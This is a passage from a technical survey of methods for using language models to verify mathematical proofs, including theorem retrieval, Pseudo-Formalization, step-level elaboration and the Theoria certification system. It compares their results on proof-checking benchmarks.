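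Pressing a model to name a theorem can also lead it to name one that doesn't apply. After a failed attempt, Mazdarani and Toxtli told the models which area of mathematics the theorem came from, which raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy from 47% to 63%. But when given the same hint for 960 altered statements that matched no valid theorem, Gemma 3 27B named a theorem for 329 of them. A checker that insists on a rule for every step may therefore invent a justification for a bad step. This risk varies a good deal between models, since Gemma 3 12B gained about as much from the hint but named no theorem for any of the altered statements.

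### Looking up what the theorem says

Once a checker has a rule's name, it needs the exact statement. A model can generate the statement without looking it up, but a small omission can change the verdict. For example, if the generated version of L'Hôpital's rule is "when both functions tend to 0, the limit of f/g equals the limit of f′/g′", step 3 of the limit solution appears valid.

A textbook or encyclopedia is enough to check a famous theorem. The grading rules for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of model-written proofs, require graders to accept any theorem that has a Wikipedia article and is easy to find, and to fail a proof that cites a theorem they cannot readily find online. This catches fabricated citations, though it also penalises proofs that cite real but obscure results.

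Search engines now exist for individual theorems in research mathematics. *Matlas*, by Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026), covers 8.07 million statements from 435,000 papers and 1,900 textbooks. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (2026) covers 9.2 million and matches the user's query against a short plain-language description of each. A checker that finds a theorem this way should read the original statement, because a short description could easily omit a hypothesis. Ju and colleagues point out that a statement often depends on definitions and theorems given earlier in its source, so even the original may not be enough on its own.

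Finding a true theorem is much easier than finding one that justifies the step. *Re²Math* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 200 places in research proofs where the author cites an outside result, removed the citation, and asked models to find a published theorem that would justify the next step. Any suitable source counted, not just the author's. Each model could make one search and open one document in full, and another model judged the results.

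Claude Opus 4.5 did best, succeeding in 14 of the 200 cases (7%). In 83 cases, Grok 4 found a statement that its source supported, but the statement justified the step in only 7 of them. Lyu and colleagues write that many of the failures were true, relevant theorems whose hypotheses or conclusions did not fit the proof. Giving the models the author's own source, where it was available, meant they did not have to search for one, but Claude still succeeded in only 9 of 71 cases (12.7%).

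These models are no longer the strongest, and they were severely limited by having only a single search through a mostly keyword-based engine. The task is also harder than checking a step that names its theorem. But the results with the source supplied suggest that the models were weak at comparing a theorem's assumptions with a particular step, apart from any difficulty in finding the theorem.

### The condition that no earlier step states

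Step 3 of the limit solution applies L'Hôpital's rule, and its premises are easy to find. Step 1 shows that both functions tend to 0, and step 2 gives their derivatives. A model that lists exactly these two steps would score 100% on precision and recall.

Of the three checks of Mukherjee and colleagues, only the second, which tests whether a step follows from its premises, could catch the mistake in step 3. The step contains no calculation, so it passes the first check, and its premises, steps 1 and 2, are both sound, so it cannot be an inherited error. A model that has learned the full rule may flag that no step shows that the quotient of derivatives has a limit, but one that has learned the rule only loosely will probably accept step 3, and nothing in the graph would reveal the gap.

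A graph of earlier steps cannot reveal this error, because its arrows connect only statements in the solution, and no earlier step states the side condition that the rule requires. Showing a checker only the premises of step 3 makes the error slightly harder to catch. Step 3 fails because the quotient of derivatives has no limit. This fact appears in step 4, which the checker doesn't see because it comes after step 3.

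To expose the gap, a checker has to start from the rule. It looks up the conditions and searches the solution for something that establishes each one:

| Condition of L'Hôpital's rule | Where the solution establishes it |
|---|---|
| Both functions tend to 0 | Step 1 |
| Both have derivatives near 0 | Step 2 |
| The derivative of the denominator is not zero near 0 | Nowhere, but cos x is close to 1 there |
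| The quotient of derivatives has a limit | Nowhere, and it is false |

The same problem arises when the solver declares its own premises. *Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) is a system for long calculations in mathematics and physics that keeps a running record of its work. Each entry lists the earlier entries and assumptions it depends on, and a separate model checks important steps using only those. A final review of the whole record also looks for assumptions the solver didn't write down. Morgensztern and colleagues acknowledge that the review will miss some, since a checker can examine an assumption only once somebody has recorded it. Listing a rule's conditions records them even when the solver never thought of them.

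An empty row in such a list is not necessarily an error, as the row about cos x shows. The checker still has to work out whether each unstated condition holds and whether the solution needed to state it.

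## Rewriting a proof as blocks with stated premises

A model can list the premises of each step without changing a solution's wording, but any condition the writer never mentioned will still be missing. Two methods from 2026 have a model rewrite the solution before judging it. One breaks the proof into self-contained blocks, each with its own premises. The other expands every step until it states all the facts it uses. Both are alternatives to the whole-proof judge, a language model that reads a complete solution in one call and gives a verdict.

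### Modules and inherited assumptions

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a format for proofs in ordinary mathematical language. It borrows its structure from proofs written for a proof assistant, where every lemma states exactly what it assumes. A proof becomes a series of modules (P, c, π), where P is a set of premises, c is a conclusion and π is a proof of c.

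Two graphs connect the modules:

- The dependency graph has an arrow from one module to another if the proof of the first uses the conclusion of the second. It must not contain a loop, because a loop would be a circular argument.
- The scope tree records inherited assumptions. If a theorem begins "Let S be a vector space", the modules inside it can use S without introducing it again. Each module has at most one parent, so it cannot inherit conflicting assumptions from two places. (A proof can have several such trees.)

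The premises available to a module are its own and those of all its ancestors in the scope tree.

The old "proof" that 1 = 2 shows what this can do. Suppose the writer first states the cancellation rule as a lemma, then uses it. The modules might be:

| Module | Premises | Conclusion | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | a and b are nonzero numbers, and a = b | 2 = 1 | By C, a + b = b, so 2b = b. Divide by b. |
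| A | Inherited from Main | (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b) | Multiply a = b by a, subtract b² and factor. |
| B | pr = qr and r ≠ 0 | p = q | Divide by r. |
| C | Inherited from Main | a + b = b | Apply B to A, with r = a − b. |

When a module uses another module's conclusion, the checker has to confirm that the other module's premises hold. To check C, it reads that B needs r ≠ 0 and that a = b, which makes r equal to 0, so B doesn't apply. The division by b in Main is fine because b is nonzero.

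This works because the solution states the cancellation rule and its condition. If the writer had just divided by a − b, there would be no module B, and the checker would have to supply the condition. The limit solution has this problem with L'Hôpital's rule, which comes from outside the text.

The definition allows a model to put an entire proof into one module, so Barkallah and colleagues also ask for short modules and a shallow scope tree. They prove that if each module has length at most L and the tree has depth at most D, the text needed to check one module grows at most in proportion to L(L + D + 1), however many modules there are. The bound holds because a module has at most D ancestors and can use at most L other modules, since naming each one takes at least one character. The theorem limits how much the model has to read but doesn't guarantee that it judges well. Less reading should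 improve its judgements, because language models tend to do worse as their input gets longer.

### From prose to a verdict

The full procedure uses the same off-the-shelf model at every stage:

1. **Translation.** The model rewrites the solution as modules. The prompt tells it to keep the original wording where possible and not to repair or strengthen anything.
2. **Comparison.** The model compares the modules with the original, looking for stronger or weaker claims, missing arguments and added ones. If it finds any, it rewrites the solution again.
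3. **Block checking.** A separate call checks each module. It sees the module's full premises, its conclusion and its proof, along with the premises and conclusions of the modules it uses, which it takes to be correct.
4. **Calibration.** A final call reads the original solution and all the objections. It discards those that are trivial or that result from the rewriting, and matches the rest to places in the original. In most of the experiments, it can also add errors that the block checks missed.

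Barkallah and colleagues repeat the procedure up to eight times and count an error if any run reports it.

They give an example from a model's solution to problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An earlier result shows that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. In the rewritten version, the checker reads the exact wording of the earlier result beside the proof that uses it, and rejects the lemma. The error is a misapplied theorem, in this case one proved earlier in the same solution.

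### Results on competition problems

Barkallah and colleagues first tested the method on *Hard2Verify*, by Pandit, Xu and colleagues, which contains 200 model-written solutions to competition problems, with 1,860 hand-labelled steps. Their method and the whole-proof judge both used GPT-5.4 mini. With eight runs each, both found about 90% of the wrong steps, but their method flagged 28% fewer correct steps as wrong per proof. In detecting whether a proof contained any error, it had much better recall than the judge, though not always better precision.

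They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| No comparison with the original | Slightly worse than the full method, at about three quarters of the cost |
| No block checks, just one call that reads the original and the rewrite | Worse than the full method, better than the whole-proof judge |
| No calibration, so every objection counts | Worse than the whole-proof judge |
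| No rewrite, one call per original step, with the whole solution visible | Fewer false alarms but many more missed errors |
| No rewrite, one call per original step, with only the problem visible | Worse than the previous variant on both counts |

The rewritten text seems to be useful in itself, since it helped even when a single call read everything. The improvement doesn't come from cutting the text into smaller pieces, because the rewritten proofs averaged 9.9 modules and the original solutions averaged 9.3 steps. It doesn't come from making many separate calls either. The fourth variant makes about as many calls as the block checks, but it needed six runs to find as many errors as the whole-proof judge found in one.

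The calibration result is harder to interpret. Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it inherits an earlier error, whereas a block check assumes that earlier results are correct and should let such a step pass. Some of the benefit of calibration may come from marking these steps as wrong rather than from removing false alarms. The calibrator also rereads the original solution and can report new errors, so the full method includes something close to a whole-proof judge that also has the block checks' findings.

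One run of the method costs about nine times as much as one run of the judge. Barkallah and colleagues report that running the judge more often does not close the gap.

### Results on research mathematics

For longer proofs, Barkallah and colleagues built ArxivMathGradingBench from 100 mathematics papers with 109 known errors. They searched for online papers whose authors had later posted a revision and noted that it corrected a theorem, lemma or proposition. The checker receives the uncorrected version. In one revision note, the author explains that the proof of Lemma 5 overlooked one of the equations defining a set, and that nobody now knows whether the main result is true.

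These errors were much harder to find. Even with eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of them and reported several errors per paper that matched nothing on the list. The new method still found more of the known errors than the judge and reported fewer unmatched ones. On a subset of 35 papers, it also beat the judge with the smaller GPT-5.4 nano and with the full GPT-5.4.

An unmatched report may identify a real error, because authors list only the errors they know about and choose to mention, so the true precision could be much higher than the measured one. Measured recall, however, may be too high. The labels give only an error's location, so if the known error is in Theorem 1, any objection to the proof of Theorem 1 counts as finding it, even if the objection is nonsense. Barkallah and colleagues tried a stricter rule that required the checker to name the same theorem or lemma, and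 their method's lead grew, but this rule doesn't test the reason for the objection either.

A third benchmark, FirstProofGradingBench, gives a checker credit only if it identifies the same defect as human referees did. Its solutions come from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems with unpublished answers. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues collected 39 solutions from four systems and had two or three specialists referee each one. Barkallah and colleagues left out one system whose proofs each contained many errors. From the rest, they kept only the solutions that every referee had rated essentially flawless or that every referee had said needed major revisions. This left 3 correct solutions and 13 flawed ones. GPT-5.5 then combined the referees' reports into a list of 24 distinct errors, each with a quotation from the solution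 and an explanation.

Barkallah and colleagues switched to GPT-5.5 for this test and gave both methods a more demanding prompt. For every outside theorem, the checker has to find the exact statement online, go through its hypotheses one at a time and say whether each holds in the proof. It must also check that the theorem's conclusion is at least as strong as what the proof uses, and look for counterexamples.

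| Method, one run | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof judge | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Pseudo-Formalization with block checks | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Further runs raised the new method's recall to 0.71 and barely changed the judge's.

The difference between 0.54 and 0.66 is only about three of the 24 errors. A language model decided which reports matched the referees' errors, and when Barkallah and colleagues checked eight of the matches credited to their own method, they disagreed with two. They don't report a similar check of the judge's matches, so the real difference could be smaller or larger. Three correct proofs are far too few to estimate how often either method would reject a good one. The method's better results than the judge on all three benchmarks are more convincing than the First Proof figures alone.

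A larger test may soon be possible. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, First Proof released a third batch on 14 October 2026, in which five systems attempted ten problems, again with referee reports.

### Expanding every step

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) leaves the proof in its original order and has the model write out each step in more detail. The expanded step must reach the same claim by the same route. If the model can't write one, the original step may contain a gap.

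The model sorts everything that a step relies on into three sets:

- Γ, the local context, contains statements from the proof itself that still apply. An assumption made for one case, for example, stops applying when that case ends.
- Σ, outside knowledge, contains nontrivial facts that come from the literature or that specialists take for granted.
- T, background theory, contains trivial facts and operations, such as arithmetic and substitution.

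A step with conclusion a is valid if a follows from Γ and Σ using T, written Γ ∪ Σ ⊢_T a, and every member of Γ, Σ and T is valid.

Sun illustrates this with the standard proof that √2 is irrational. One step infers that a is even because a² is even. Its local context is that a² is even and that a is an integer, which the proof doesn't repeat at that point. Its outside knowledge is that an integer with an even square is even. A later step substitutes a = 2k into 2b² = a² to get 2b² = 4k². That step uses only substitution and arithmetic, so it needs no outside knowledge.

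The set Σ records the rule behind a step separately, which the premise graphs in the previous section did not do. For each fact in Σ, the model must state the fact exactly, give a proof or a precise source, and explain why it applies here. For step 3 of the limit solution, Σ would include L'Hôpital's rule.

Each step is in one of three states and starts as *open*. It becomes *verified* once the expanded version is complete and every outside fact has a proof or source. It becomes *flawed* only if the model can produce an explicit witness, such as a false statement, an invalid inference or a theorem whose conditions fail. If the model only fails to justify a difficult step, the step stays open.

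When the model marks a step as flawed, it re-examines the witness in response to a separate prompt. If the problem is loose wording or an unstated convention, the step goes back to open. The model can also split a step that contains several inferences, and each part starts as open.

The proof passes only if every step is verified. It fails if the model confirms a flaw, or if five attempts in a row neither verify nor split an open step. A user would therefore want to know whether a rejection means that the model found an error or only that it stopped making progress.

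Sun's log of one long run shows these rules in use. One step in a topology proof combined two claims about an invariant called the signature. The model split it into the two claims and a step that joined them, which made it clear that most of the other open steps depended on those claims. It then marked the joining step as flawed because a published theorem seemed to contradict the step's formula. When it checked again, it found that the theorem concerned a different construction, and it reopened the step.

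### The 21-proof test

Sun tested the method on 21 model-written proofs from First Proof's first batch, 11 valid and 10 invalid. All the checkers used GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. Sun's method and two others ran through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A checker got credit for rejecting an invalid proof only if it also identified a wrong step. The table gives averages over three trials.

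| Checker | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's method | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Sun's method rejected all ten invalid proofs, while the whole-proof judges rejected about eight. But Sun's method also failed to verify three of the valid proofs. For a rough comparison, *LeanSide* (2026), which translates proofs into Lean, failed to verify about the same share of fully correct proofs, marking 11 of 56 as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete.

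The sentence-by-sentence checker judged as many proofs correctly as Sun's method. Judging by its prompts, it also used the three states, the demand for a witness and the splitting of steps, and lacked only the three sets and the rules about outside theorems. With these additions, Sun's method judged one more invalid proof correctly and one fewer valid proof. Sun's original abstract says that the ablation "demonstrates" that the constraints are indispensable. The later conference version, *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*, uses "suggests", but even that seems strong for a difference of one proof each way.

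The proof that all the other checkers accepted came from Aletheia, a mathematics agent built by Google DeepMind. It uses the fact that if a space X covers a space Y in two layers, the Euler characteristic of X is twice that of Y. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, rate the proof critically flawed because this fact requires finiteness conditions that the proof doesn't justify. In Sun's scheme the fact belongs in Σ, so the model has to find a source for it and give a reason it applies.

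Sun then ran the method ten more times on a shortened version of this proof. It accepted the proof once, after marking the bad step as verified without examining it carefully. When it did call the step flawed, it said the claim contradicted earlier statements, which is a poor reason to reject a step in a proof by contradiction, where the writer is trying to reach a contradiction. So the perfect score on invalid proofs wouldn't hold up over many runs, and some of the rejections may be right for the wrong reason.

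The labels are debatable too. The method accepted another Aletheia proof, for problem 8, which Sun counts as valid. Feng and colleagues report that only five of the seven experts they consulted rated it correct. The other two considered it incomplete because it lacked detail, and most of the seven found parts of it vague. If those two are right, the method accepted an invalid proof.

The models may also have seen discussions of these proofs. Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned First Proof, but a model could still have learned about the proofs in training. When Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro in a single prompt to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, it classified all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects that it had learned from First Proof material online. That may be right, but GPT-5.4 may have done so too. With only 21 proofs, it is also hard to rule out the simpler explanation that Gemini 3.1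 Pro is good at this task and the prompt was better.

### The subgroup assumed to be linear

Of the three valid proofs that Sun's method couldn't verify, one is about a discrete subgroup of a semisimple Lie group, which is a kind of continuous symmetry group. The proof needs the subgroup to be linear, meaning that its elements can be represented as invertible matrices that combine by matrix multiplication, but neither the problem nor the proof mentions this.

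Specialists in this area normally take the groups to be linear, so they would read that assumption into the problem. The general definition of a semisimple Lie group doesn't include it, and some of these groups can't be written as matrices. The model identified the missing assumption but did not add it, and could not finish verifying the proof. When Sun supplied the assumption together with a sketch of the reference solution, the model verified every step. It isn't clear whether the assumption alone would have been enough.

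The other two failures, both in proofs for problem 10, are similar. The proofs invert the diagonal entries of a matrix given only as positive semidefinite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, so by the literal definition this is the same mistake as dividing by a − b. But the matrix comes from a kernel function, and specialists expect the kernels used in practice to give strictly positive diagonal entries.

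Sun calls these rejections "pedantic hyper-rigor". I'd be wrong to treat them as worthless, though.

A reader who wanted to apply the result to a group that isn't linear would need this warning. The verdict "valid if the subgroup is linear" would be more useful than "not verified", and a specialist could confirm it in seconds. Sun proposes something similar for future systems, which would refer such ambiguities to a human expert.

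### When the rewrite changes the proof

The main objection to both methods is that the model may check a different proof from the one it received. It might repair the proof by adding the missing condition to step 3 of the limit solution, which would move the first error to step 5, or by replacing the argument with the correct calculation, which would remove the error. It might also drop a condition that the writer stated and then reject a sound step.

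Barkallah and colleagues try to prevent this in the translation prompt, which is especially strict for First Proof. If the original asserts a step without justification, the proof in the corresponding module must be the single word "None". This rule is important because First Proof's referees found that these solutions often glossed over the hardest steps.

Comparing the rewrite with the original is a second, limited safeguard. The model gets three attempts at rewriting a competition solution and five at a paper. If the last attempt still has discrepancies, the procedure uses it anyway. Removing the comparison made little difference on Hard2Verify. Perhaps the first rewrite is usually faithful, or the model overlooks the same changes when comparing that it overlooked when rewriting.

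Calibration is better at catching errors that the rewrite introduces than errors in the original that the rewrite fixes. If the rewrite introduces an error, the block check flags it, and the calibrator can find that the original was correct. An error that the rewrite fixes leaves the block check with nothing to flag. The calibrator may still notice that error when it reads the original, except in the First Proof version, where the prompt forbids it to report errors in modules that no block check flagged. That version also reuses one rewrite for all the runs, so every run would probably miss an error that the rewrite fixed.

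A program can do part of the comparison when the translation is into a formal language. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate a legal rule into formal logic, back into English and into logic again, then use a formal tool to test whether the two logical versions are equivalent. No such tool exists for two versions of a proof in ordinary language. Even a translation into Lean can still rely on a language model for the comparison. *ProofBridge* (2025) uses one to judge whether the Lean theorem means the same as the original.

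Sun's method has fewer safeguards. The prompt requires the model to copy every mathematical sentence of the original word for word into its notes, and it forbids verifying a step by substituting a different argument. But the model decides whether what it adds when expanding a step follows the original argument, and Sun doesn't check these decisions separately.

According to the log of the topology proof, the model closed the last gap by moving from real to complex numbers, citing a known formula there and carrying the result back. Sun describes this as building a "local bridge". The writer may have had this argument in mind, but the model supplied it, with help from a sketch of the reference solution. The verdict "verified" therefore shows that someone can complete the proof, which is weaker than showing that the written proof is complete. This might also explain why the method accepted the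 proof for problem 8 that two experts found too sketchy.

Neither Barkallah and colleagues nor Sun reports how often their rewrites repair a real error. One could measure this by deleting a necessary argument from correct proofs and counting how often the rewrites restore it.

No proof spells out everything, so a checker has to fill some gaps. In the First Proof experiment, Barkallah and colleagues let the block checker fill routine gaps but required it to record, for each module it accepted, what was missing and how it filled the gap. Readers can then decide whether the writer was entitled to leave out what the checker added.

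## Requiring a justification for every change between steps

A checker can keep a running list of everything a solution has established and demand a reason whenever the list changes. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system that works this way. It rewrites a solution as a series of states. Each state is an ordered list of statements that hold at that point in the argument, and the first entry holds the answer, which starts as "ANSWER = ?". Every move from one state to the next carries exactly one justification:

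- A citation names a theorem, identity, definition, law or rule of inference.
- A computation is a mechanical operation such as arithmetic, algebra or going through a list of cases.
- A problem-given fact is one that the problem states outright. Anything that merely follows from the problem needs a citation or a computation.

The triangle solution might look like this:

| State | Change | Justification |
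|---|---|---|
| 0 | ANSWER = ? A right triangle has legs of 5 cm and 12 cm and hypotenuse c. | None, since this is the starting point |
| 1 | Add c² = 5² + 12² | Citation: Pythagorean theorem |
| 2 | Add c² = 169 | Computation |
| 3 | Add c > 0 | Citation: lengths are positive |
| 4 | Add c = 13 | Computation |
| 5 | ANSWER = 5 + 12 + c | Citation: definition of perimeter |
| 6 | ANSWER = 30 cm | Computation |

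State 3 is the usually unwritten premise that rules out c = −13. Without it, the computation would not justify state 4.

Write Sᵢ for the state after step i, eᵢ for the evidence given for that step, τ for the type of justification and P for the problem. Let Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) be the set of substantive changes between two states, such as claims added, removed or strengthened, or definitions altered. Let L_τ(eᵢ; Sᵢ₋₁, P) be the set of changes that the evidence licenses, given the previous state and the problem. The step is acceptable if

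Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) ⊆ L_τ(eᵢ; Sᵢ₋₁, P).

The justification must cover everything that changed, and any premise it needs must already be in the previous state. Saldivar and Slivinski call this rule completeness of change.

A step can fail this test even if its conclusion is true, as when a solution gets from 16/64 to 1/4 by "cancelling the sixes".

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study co-written by both of Theoria's creators, gives a longer example, a 16-step version of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof multiplies all the primes on a supposedly complete list, adds 1 to get a number N, and then needs a prime that divides N. A textbook would usually get that prime in one sentence. Here, one step adds N > 1, which is the side condition of the theorem needed. The next step adds the theorem itself, that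 every integer greater than 1 has a prime divisor, and a third applies it to N.

### From a solution to a certificate

Language models do all the work in Theoria, in separate calls:

1. A solver writes an answer in ordinary prose.
2. A formalizer rewrites the answer as states. It has to add each premise in its own justified step before using it, and it can reject the solution immediately if it finds a false fact or an unjustified leap.
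3. Judges check the steps in parallel, with a different prompt for each type of justification. The computation judge redoes the calculation, the citation judge checks that the cited result exists and applies, and the problem-given judge looks for the fact in the problem. A further judge audits state 0, where the answer must still be open and every other entry must come from the problem.
4. If a judge rejects a step, a pedantry filter reviews its numbered objections. The filter overrides the rejection only if every objection is pedantic.
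5. If a substantive objection remains, the system can add a standard convention as an explicit premise. Practitioners must assume the convention by default, it must have a published source, and adding it must fully resolve the objection.
6. If that fails, the formalizer tries to repair the proof or asks the solver for a new answer. After a limited number of attempts, the system either certifies the answer or declines to.

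The pedantry filter was needed even for Euclid's proof. The second step shortened the label "Assumption H (for contradiction)" to "Assumption H", and the citation judge rejected the step because the citation did not cover that change. The filter overrode the rejection, and the record lists the proof as unconditionally certified. The override seems right here, but it shows that "certified" can mean that a judge rejected a step and another model overrode the rejection.

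Recording the conventions a derivation uses would allow a conditional verdict on cases like the Lie group proof that Sun's method could not verify. For that proof, the recorded assumption would be that the subgroup is linear.

Some conventions are less harmless. Gupta and colleagues give two conventions that the system recorded. Setting the speed of light to 1 in a relativity calculation only fixes the units, but restricting a question about high-energy regularization to quantum field theories narrows the question. In their rerun of Theoria with open-weight models, 52 of 54 answers certified without added conventions matched the answer key, compared with 40 of 51 certified with them. The two groups contain different problems, so the conventions may not be the cause. But a reader should probably check the conventions first, especially since a model supplies the source for each one and Gupta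 and colleagues did not check these sources independently.

Because of repair, a certificate also applies to the final list of states, which may contain a different argument from the solver's first attempt, or even a different answer. Saldivar and Slivinski do not describe a separate comparison with the original text like the one in Pseudo-Formalization. This matters little to someone who just wants a reliable answer, but finding out whether the original derivation was sound would require looking at the first round of verdicts and checking that the formalizer had not already changed the argument.

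### Does a hidden premise have to show up?

Saldivar and Slivinski argue that their format makes hidden premises visible. They separate two ways of missing an error. In an exposure failure, the written proof contains nothing that a correct checker could object to. In a judge failure, the error is visible but the judge overlooks it. The probability of missing an error is then

P(miss) = P(not exposed) + P(exposed) × P(judge misses it, given that it is exposed).

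Suppose a step depends on a premise c that is not in the previous state and does not follow from the cited evidence. If c appears in the new state, it is an unjustified change, and if it does not appear, the new state is incomplete. A correct checker would reject the step in both cases.

The old "proof" that 1 = 2 shows the difference between the two cases. Going from (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b) to a + b = b requires a − b ≠ 0. If the formalizer writes "a − b ≠ 0" as a new entry, the judge can check that specific claim, which is false because a = b. If the formalizer leaves it out, the only change is the new equation, and the judge has to recognize that division requires a nonzero divisor and that the list doesn't contain this condition, just as it would when reading ordinary prose.

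The argument is correct about an ideal checker, but it depends on the states listing every premise, and a language model writes the states. The instruction to add premises before using them makes omissions less likely, but the model will still omit a condition if it fails to identify that a step needs it.

Some evidence suggests that judges detect an unsupported claim more easily than a missing step. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four small models worked solutions to grade-school problems and asked whether the answer followed. Some solutions had a required step deleted, and others had an invented fact added. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, rejected 29% of the solutions with an invented fact, 5% of those with a missing step and 2% of the intact ones. The three smaller models showed no such difference. A reader can sometimes infer the missing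 step, so accepting those solutions isn't always a mistake. The four models are also much weaker judges than the ones in Theoria's main evaluation, and they were given prose rather than states.

In the open-weight rerun, an outside model flagged an unsupported required step in 20 of 105 certified proofs, although it saw only part of each state. If any of these objections are right, a proof can pass the whole procedure while relying on hidden premises.

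### The limit solution

In the limit solution, let f = x² sin(1/x) and g = sin x. After step 2, the state contains the claim that f and g both tend to 0 as x tends to 0, along with their derivatives. Step 3 adds the claim that the limit of f/g equals the limit of f′/g′, and cites L'Hôpital's rule.

The citation does not justify this change, because no entry in the state establishes that f′/g′ has a limit. A careful formalizer would have tried to add that condition as a separate step and failed to justify it, because it is false. If the formalizer skips the condition, the citation judge has to check for it unprompted. The judge also has the whole proof as context, so it can find the statement in step 4 that f′/g′ has no limit.

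The judge might also object that nothing in the state establishes that cos x is nonzero near 0. The pedantry filter would probably dismiss that objection if it were the only one. But the objection about the missing limit is substantive, so the rejection stands. The system might then repair the solution with the bound on x sin(1/x) and certify the correct answer, 0.

Saldivar and Slivinski predict that their format gives no advantage with misapplied theorems, because the judge has to know the theorem's hypotheses however the proof is written. Yet the missing condition in step 3 also fits their definition of a hidden premise, since the step needs it and neither the previous state nor the citation supplies it. So one of their results implies that the format will expose this error, and another implies that it gives no advantage. The natural way to reconcile them is that the format helps only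 when the formalizer writes the condition down. In their test on 95 proofs with planted errors, Theoria did better than a whole-proof judge on hidden premises and fabricated citations, but no better on misapplied theorems.

### Errors that look like licensed changes

Even a perfect judge cannot find an error if every change between states appears to have a valid justification. Saldivar and Slivinski give two examples. The first is a misread problem. If state 0 says "at least" where the problem says "at most", every later step can be sound and the answer still wrong. The audit of state 0 is meant to catch this, but it can miss a subtle misreading. Proof assistants have the same weakness, because a formal proof can be valid while its theorem misstates the original problem.

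The second is a term that changes meaning between steps. For example, one step might be that the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 2 have the same size, because doubling matches their points one to one. A later step might be that intervals of the same size have the same length, which is true if "size" means length. Each step is correct under one meaning of "size", but together they imply that 1 = 2. A judge would detect a conclusion this absurd, but it might miss a shift in meaning that led to a plausible one.

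Theoria also relies on the judge, rather than a program, to find the changes between states. The judge reads both lists and decides what is different, which gets harder if the formalizer rewords a whole state to change one phrase. Saldivar and Slivinski suggest naming each addition, deletion and substitution. They also acknowledge that the pedantry filter can dismiss a real error, that the system can treat a debatable assumption as standard, and that the three types of justification fit statistical or experimental reasoning poorly.

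### Results on expert problems

The main evaluation uses questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. Some of the original questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used expert review and model checks to identify 668 questions they could keep unchanged, which they call the Gold subset. Saldivar and Slivinski drew 200 text-only questions from this subset. Content filters blocked 6 and the software crashed on 9, which left 185.

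Saldivar and Slivinski compared Theoria with two whole-proof judges, Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. Each judge gave every solution a confidence score. They took each judge's 105 highest-scoring solutions to match the number that Theoria certified. They also ran Opus again with instructions to abstain when unsure.

| Method | Answers certified | Matching the key |
|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | All 185 | 155 (83.8%) |
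| Theoria | 105 | 96 (91.4%) |
| Opus, highest scores | 105 | 97 (92.4%) |
| Codex, highest scores | 105 | 98 (93.3%) |
| Opus, allowed to abstain | 148 | 134 (90.5%) |

With 105 answers each, the differences between Theoria and the two judges are far too small to be meaningful. The 95% interval for Theoria runs from 84.5% to 95.4%. Saldivar and Slivinski emphasise that Opus, when allowed to abstain, certified 14 wrong answers, compared with Theoria's 9. But Opus also certified 38 more correct answers than Theoria, at almost the same precision, so many users would prefer it.

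The percentages measure agreement with the answer key, not whether the steps are sound. Saldivar and Slivinski also report 100% precision if they count Theoria as correct wherever its disagreement with the key is defensible. This looks too generous, because when they had a panel of four models review the nine disagreements, the panel consistently favoured the key in one case and Theoria in two, and was divided or undecided in the other six.

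When Theoria declines an answer, that is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Of the 80 answers it declined, 58 were correct. It also declined many correct answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. There it certified 34 of 65 answers, 33 of them correct, but declined 26 other correct ones. It certified all 7 general physics answers but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry, where Saldivar and Slivinski think the reasoning is hard to express as states.

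Theoria gives readers a list of steps they can inspect. A mathematician who doubts a certified answer can look for the doubtful change and read the reason given for it, whereas a confidence score of 0.9 alone doesn't show where to look.

### Combining Theoria with whole-proof judges

Saldivar and Slivinski found that the methods often certified different wrong answers, which they attribute to the difference in format. Theoria and Opus shared 2 errors among the 14 problems that at least one of them got wrong, while Theoria and Codex shared 4 of 11. However, Opus and Codex, which are both whole-proof judges, also shared only 4 of 11, so much of the difference may come from using different models. The counts are approximate because the list they come from has eight errors for Theoria, while the main result has nine.

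Because the errors differ, requiring agreement removes some of them:

| Certify an answer if | Answers certified | Matching the key |
|---|---|---|
| All three methods accept it | 67 | 65 (97.0%) |
| Theoria and Opus accept it | 77 | 74 (96.1%) |
| Theoria and Codex accept it | 86 | 82 (95.3%) |
| At least two methods accept it | 109 | 102 (93.6%) |
| Any method accepts it | 140 | 125 (89.3%) |

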